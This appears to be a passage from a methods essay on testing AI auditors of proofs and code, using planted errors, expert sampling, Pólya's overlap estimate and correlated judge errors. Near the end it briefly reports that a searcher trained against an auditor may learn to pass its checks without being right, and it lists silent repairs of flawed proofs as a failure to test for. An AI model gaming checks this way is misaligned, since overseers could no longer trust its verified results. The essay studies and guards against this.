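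One round of verdicts is enough to predict how much an auditor will help. Lu and colleagues used one round to calculate the expected gain for 144 pairings of solver and auditor, then let each solver retry a problem until the auditor accepted an answer. The calculation predicted the actual improvement well, and better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three. Their tasks had answers that a program could check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the prediction works for proofs.

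### Plant errors among sound proofs

A tester can take proofs that experts have confirmed, plant one error in each of half of them, and submit them all to the auditor in random order. The share of planted errors that the auditor misses is its false acceptance rate, and the share of untouched proofs that it rejects is its false rejection rate.

If a test includes only proofs with planted errors, an overly strict auditor can look excellent. For *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the physicist Fang Zhou planted 65 defects in software for X-ray astronomy and added 69 sound changes as controls. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the other 47 and caught 46, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. Most of those rejections were based on real weaknesses, usually in the tests that came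 with the code, so some controls were less sound than Zhou had intended.

Zhou tried eight models as auditors. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls, which were sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most controls.

The test should also record why the auditor rejected a proof. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of sound and flawed solutions annotated by experts, points out that most studies of AI oversight check only whether the verdict was right. If an auditor rejects flawed proofs without finding the flaw, we have less reason to expect it to keep rejecting them on harder problems. In Zhou's test, GPT-5.6 Sol named the planted defect in 44 of its 46 correct rejections.

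A tester can make mistakes when matching an auditor's objections to known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* used a small model to match them by location. If the known correction was to Theorem 1, an objection to Proposition 1.1 inside its proof counted as a match, even though the mistake might have been in Proposition 1.2. Planted errors allow a stricter comparison because the tester knows which line changed.

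#### Which errors to plant

A useful test of an auditor includes missing cases, circular arguments and unproved key steps as well as changed signs and numbers, because some errors are much easier to find than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research manuscripts. One of them changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one passage while the results still gave the original figure, which a reviewer can catch by comparing the two passages. Deleting a case from a proof may leave no such contradiction, and *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that auditors struggle most with failures that require scrutiny of the whole argument.

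A model can plant errors with little human effort, but they may be too easy to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people plant errors in official solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors, then criticize and revise its work until each solution seemed to deserve the intended mark. The tested models' agreement with the correct marks was slightly higher on Claude's set, by 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results on the two sets were strongly correlated, so machine-planted errors may still be good enough for comparing auditors.

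A planted error can be more or less serious than intended, so a person should check each one. Experts graded 50 of the machine-made solutions out of seven, and their marks were within one point of the intended mark 83% of the time. The model that planted the errors should not be the auditor under test, which is why the team left Opus 4.6, the model it used to plant them, out of its comparison.

The test should also give the auditor only what it will have in normal use. When the models saw just the problem and the solution, their best agreement with the experts was 0.53, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Most models did better when they also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

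#### What a perfect score leaves open

If an auditor misses a share m of errors, the chance that it catches all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so an auditor that catches every planted error could still have a miss rate of about 3/n.

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be near | Accepted results that could be wrong, if p = 10% and r = 5% |
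|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 49% |
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 9% |

Even if the auditor catches all 30 planted errors, half of the lemmas the pipeline accepts could still be wrong. Having the auditor read each error ten times is less informative than testing it on 300 different errors, because it tends to give the same result each time it reads the same error.

These limits also assume that the planted errors are as hard to find as the searcher's own. In Zhou's test, 11 of the defects came from objections the AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so it was known to catch errors of those kinds. In a long search, the remaining errors are more likely to be of kinds the auditor tends to miss, because those are the ones that survive its checks.

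### Repeat the verdict

Submitting the same proof several times shows how much of an auditor's performance is luck. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted code containing one of Zhou's defects, but rejected the same code in two later runs. The GPT models also gave conflicting verdicts on ten submissions of the same sound code.

Repeated verdicts are most informative when the tester looks at each planted error separately. For example, an auditor that reads 40 flawed proofs ten times each might catch 28 of the errors every time, 8 about half the time, and 4 never.

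A single reading would catch about 32 of the 40 errors. Reading each proof ten times and rejecting it if any reading raises an objection would catch 36. More readings might catch one or two of the remaining four, since ten readings would all miss an error about 6% of the time if each had a 25% chance of catching it. The auditor would probably keep missing the rest however many times it read the proofs, so catching them would require something like the specialized instructions that Naik and colleagues used.

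On new lemmas, where nobody knows the right verdict, ten identical verdicts show only that the auditor is consistent.

### Have experts mark a random sample

Planted errors test whether the auditor catches mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the mistakes that the searcher actually makes, experts can check a random sample of the results that the auditor accepted. This gives a direct estimate of the share of accepted results that are wrong, without needing p, a or r.

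The sample of accepted results has to be random, because the ones people choose to read may be unusually interesting or suspicious. The experts shouldn't know the auditor's verdict, which might influence them. Mixing in some rejected results keeps them from guessing it.

If 5 of 50 accepted results turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. At First Proof's rate of up to a day and a half per solution, checking 50 research proofs could take one referee 75 days. Short lemmas should take far less time.

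Experts also make mistakes. The two experts in Ospanov's team gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, although they were within a point of each other on 85%. In *Hard2Verify*, experts had passed five flawed solutions. One relied on a theorem that does not exist, and another treated an upper bound as an exact value.

A third concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution included the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle. One counterexample is a square cut in half by a horizontal line, with only the bottom half cut in two by a vertical line. The vertical line stops in the middle of the square, where only two of the three rectangles have a corner.

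A perfect auditor would have rejected these five of the 42 supposedly valid solutions, so the test would have given it a false rejection rate of 12%. To limit this problem, two experts can mark each proof separately and then settle their differences. They should also recheck any auditor objection that contradicts their mark before counting it as an error.

Random sampling measures false rejections poorly when valid results are rare. In the example of 1,000 lemmas, the auditor rejected 770, of which only 5 were valid. A sample of 50 rejected lemmas would probably contain none of the 5 valid ones.

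### Set a threshold on valid proofs

False rejections are easier to measure with proofs already known to be valid. The same proofs can also be used to set the cutoff for any auditor that gives a score, such as OSVerify or a group of auditors that votes.

Nie and colleagues used 100 other Putnam solutions to choose a cutoff, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Their rule keeps the risk of exceeding that limit to at most 10%, so it allows fewer than five rejections in the sample. A cutoff that rejects five of the 100 would exceed the limit about half the time, because the sample may happen to contain unusually easy proofs.

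| Valid proofs in the sample | Rejections allowed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 5 |

This assurance requires at least 45 valid proofs, even if the cutoff rejects none of them. With 200, the auditor can be stricter and still meet the limit.

Choosing a cutoff this way doesn't measure how many flawed proofs the auditor accepts, and the cutoff applies only to proofs like those in the sample. A small model's valid proofs may leave out more than polished official solutions do, so a cutoff that accepts the official solutions may reject many of the model's valid proofs.

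Nie and colleagues limit false rejections because they expect experts to read every accepted result. A pipeline that builds on accepted lemmas without expert review can instead limit false acceptances by doing the same calculation with known flawed proofs. With 100 flawed proofs and a 5% limit, at most one can pass the cutoff.

### Estimate the errors that nobody reported

When two auditors read the same paper, the overlap between their lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors neither reported.

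Suppose one auditor finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first auditor found 8 of the second's 10 errors, or 80%. If the auditors work independently, the first probably found about 80% of all the errors, which suggests a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different errors, so about one remains. In general,

total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

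In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) traces this formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations from repeated captures, and software engineers use it to estimate the defects left after an inspection.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a slightly different version of Pólya's formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives (13 × 11) / 9 − 1, or about 14.9. It also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, a case where Pólya's formula would divide by zero.

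The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared errors. With 7 instead of 8, the total would be about 17, and with 9 it would be about 13.

False objections make the estimate too high, because the other auditor is unlikely to repeat them. Ecologists have the same problem when they misread an animal's DNA and record a new animal that is never found again. If 3 of the first auditor's 12 objections are false and the second auditor made none of them, the corrected estimate is 9 × 10 / 8, or about 11 errors instead of 15. Someone should therefore confirm the objections before counting them.

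Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the paper contains ten more errors that neither auditor can detect, the true total is 25, but the auditors' lists don't change and the formula still gives 15. Even without shared blind spots, the estimate can be too low if some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a paper has 8 obvious errors that both auditors always find and 12 subtle ones that each auditor independently has a 25% chance of finding. Each would find about 11 errors, and about 9 would be on both lists, so the formula would give about 14 errors instead of 20.

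Language models probably share blind spots. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models and experts to list the limitations of biomedical papers, and the models' lists overlapped with one another considerably more than the experts' lists did. If the same holds for proofs, comparing a model's list of errors with a person's would give a better estimate of how many errors a proof contains than comparing two models' lists. An estimate from two models is best treated as a minimum, once someone has removed the false objections.

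### When auditors make the same mistakes

Requiring two auditors to accept a result helps less if they miss the same errors. If each misses a share m of flawed proofs and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

The correlation is 0 if the auditors' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same proofs. For two auditors that each miss 15%:

| Correlation | Flawed proofs that both miss |
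|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 15% |

Correlation between two auditors' misses can determine whether a pipeline can safely build on the lemmas that both accept. Suppose 10% of the submitted lemmas are valid and both auditors accept 90% of those. About 18% of the lemmas that both accept are wrong if their misses are independent, and about 46% are wrong if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

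Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlated errors in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

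k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

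Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The correlation between current auditors of proofs could be quite different, because the validity of a proof is usually less open to interpretation and most of the models Kohli tested are now old.

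*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger study, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models also tended to agree more, which suggests that two of the strongest models may not be the best pair. These agreement rates can't replace ρ in the formula above because they measure agreement on the same wrong answer.

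A weaker second auditor can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first auditor's. Suppose the first auditor misses 15% of flawed proofs. If the second also misses 15% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 9% of flawed proofs get past both. If the second misses 20% but the correlation is only 0.1, about 4% do.

A tester can compare candidates for a second auditor by planting errors and counting how many both auditors miss. If each auditor misses 15 of 100 planted errors, they would share about 2 misses if their misses were independent, while 9 shared misses would mean a correlation of about 0.5. The tester should also count how many valid proofs at least one of the two rejects, because a second auditor that rejects every proof would share no misses with the first.

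### Test the corrections too

The same method can test an auditor's repairs, if the tester plants errors whose right correction is known.

| Submitted to the auditor | Right response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that if 36 divides n², then 6 divides n, with "2 and 3" changed to "4 and 9" | Change the numbers back and report it | Passing the proof after a silent repair |
| The lemma that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n | Conclude only that 6 divides n, and flag later results that need 12 | Patching the proof and keeping the false lemma |
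| A proof about distances without the case 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | Add the case, or use an argument that needs no cases | Writing "the other cases are similar" |
| A sound proof | Change nothing | Spoiling a valid step or dropping an assumption |

The last row measures how often the auditor damages good work. The 3/n limit applies here too, so if the auditor damages none of 30 untouched proofs, its true damage rate could still be as high as about 10%.

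A repair can differ from the original and still be right, so comparing the wording isn't enough. Each repaired proof needs the same fresh check as any other correction.

Repairing a planted error is usually easier than repairing a weak searcher's proof, because undoing one altered line restores a sound proof, whereas the searcher's argument may not be close to any correct proof. An auditor may also restore a well-known proof from memory. A harder test would use unpublished proofs, or the searcher's own failed attempts to prove lemmas, provided an expert has already worked out how to repair those attempts.

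### Who checks the checker?

All of these tests compare the auditor's findings with a reference that the tester assumes is right, such as an expert's mark or the label on a planted error. Sometimes another language model makes the comparison. Zhou used one to decide whether an objection matched the planted defect, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* used one to match errors by location.

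*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for how networks of AI agents should verify claims, describes a regress in measuring a judge's accuracy. The measurement requires correct labels, and if another model supplies them, someone has to measure that model's accuracy too, even if it is stronger than the judge.

Kohli cites a theoretical limit on how far a model can replace expert labels. If the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, correcting for the judge's biases can at most halve the number of labels needed. A stronger auditor might reduce that number further, but showing that it is stronger on this searcher's proofs also requires labels.

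An experiment can settle some claims without another auditor, as the counterexample n = 6 does for the lemma about 12, but it can rarely prove a general theorem.

A formal proof in Lean can establish that a general statement is true, if we trust Lean's kernel and whoever confirmed that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Lean can also help test an ordinary auditor. The tester can randomly choose 50 lemmas that the auditor accepted and try to prove or refute each one in Lean. Choosing the lemmas that are easiest to formalize would make the auditor look better if those are also the least likely to be wrong. Lemmas neither proved nor refuted remain undecided, and the original arguments for the proved ones may still be flawed.

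Expert judgment is less conclusive, but it is still needed to decide what a statement was intended to mean and whether an omitted step is acceptable. Experts who work separately also provide evidence that doesn't depend on which errors a model tends to miss.

An auditor's test results apply only to the conditions of the test. Idrissi recommends continuing independent audits even of systems with a good record, because a system may perform differently after an update, on another subject, or on problems selected by a new workflow. A searcher trained against an auditor may also learn to pass its checks without being right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) document this risk in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, and recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's own output at both the start and the end of training.

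One way to keep testing is to plant a few errors in the pipeline's ordinary work and track whether the auditor's miss rate changes. The pipeline has to keep a private record of these errors and remove any that the auditor accepts before another proof relies on them.
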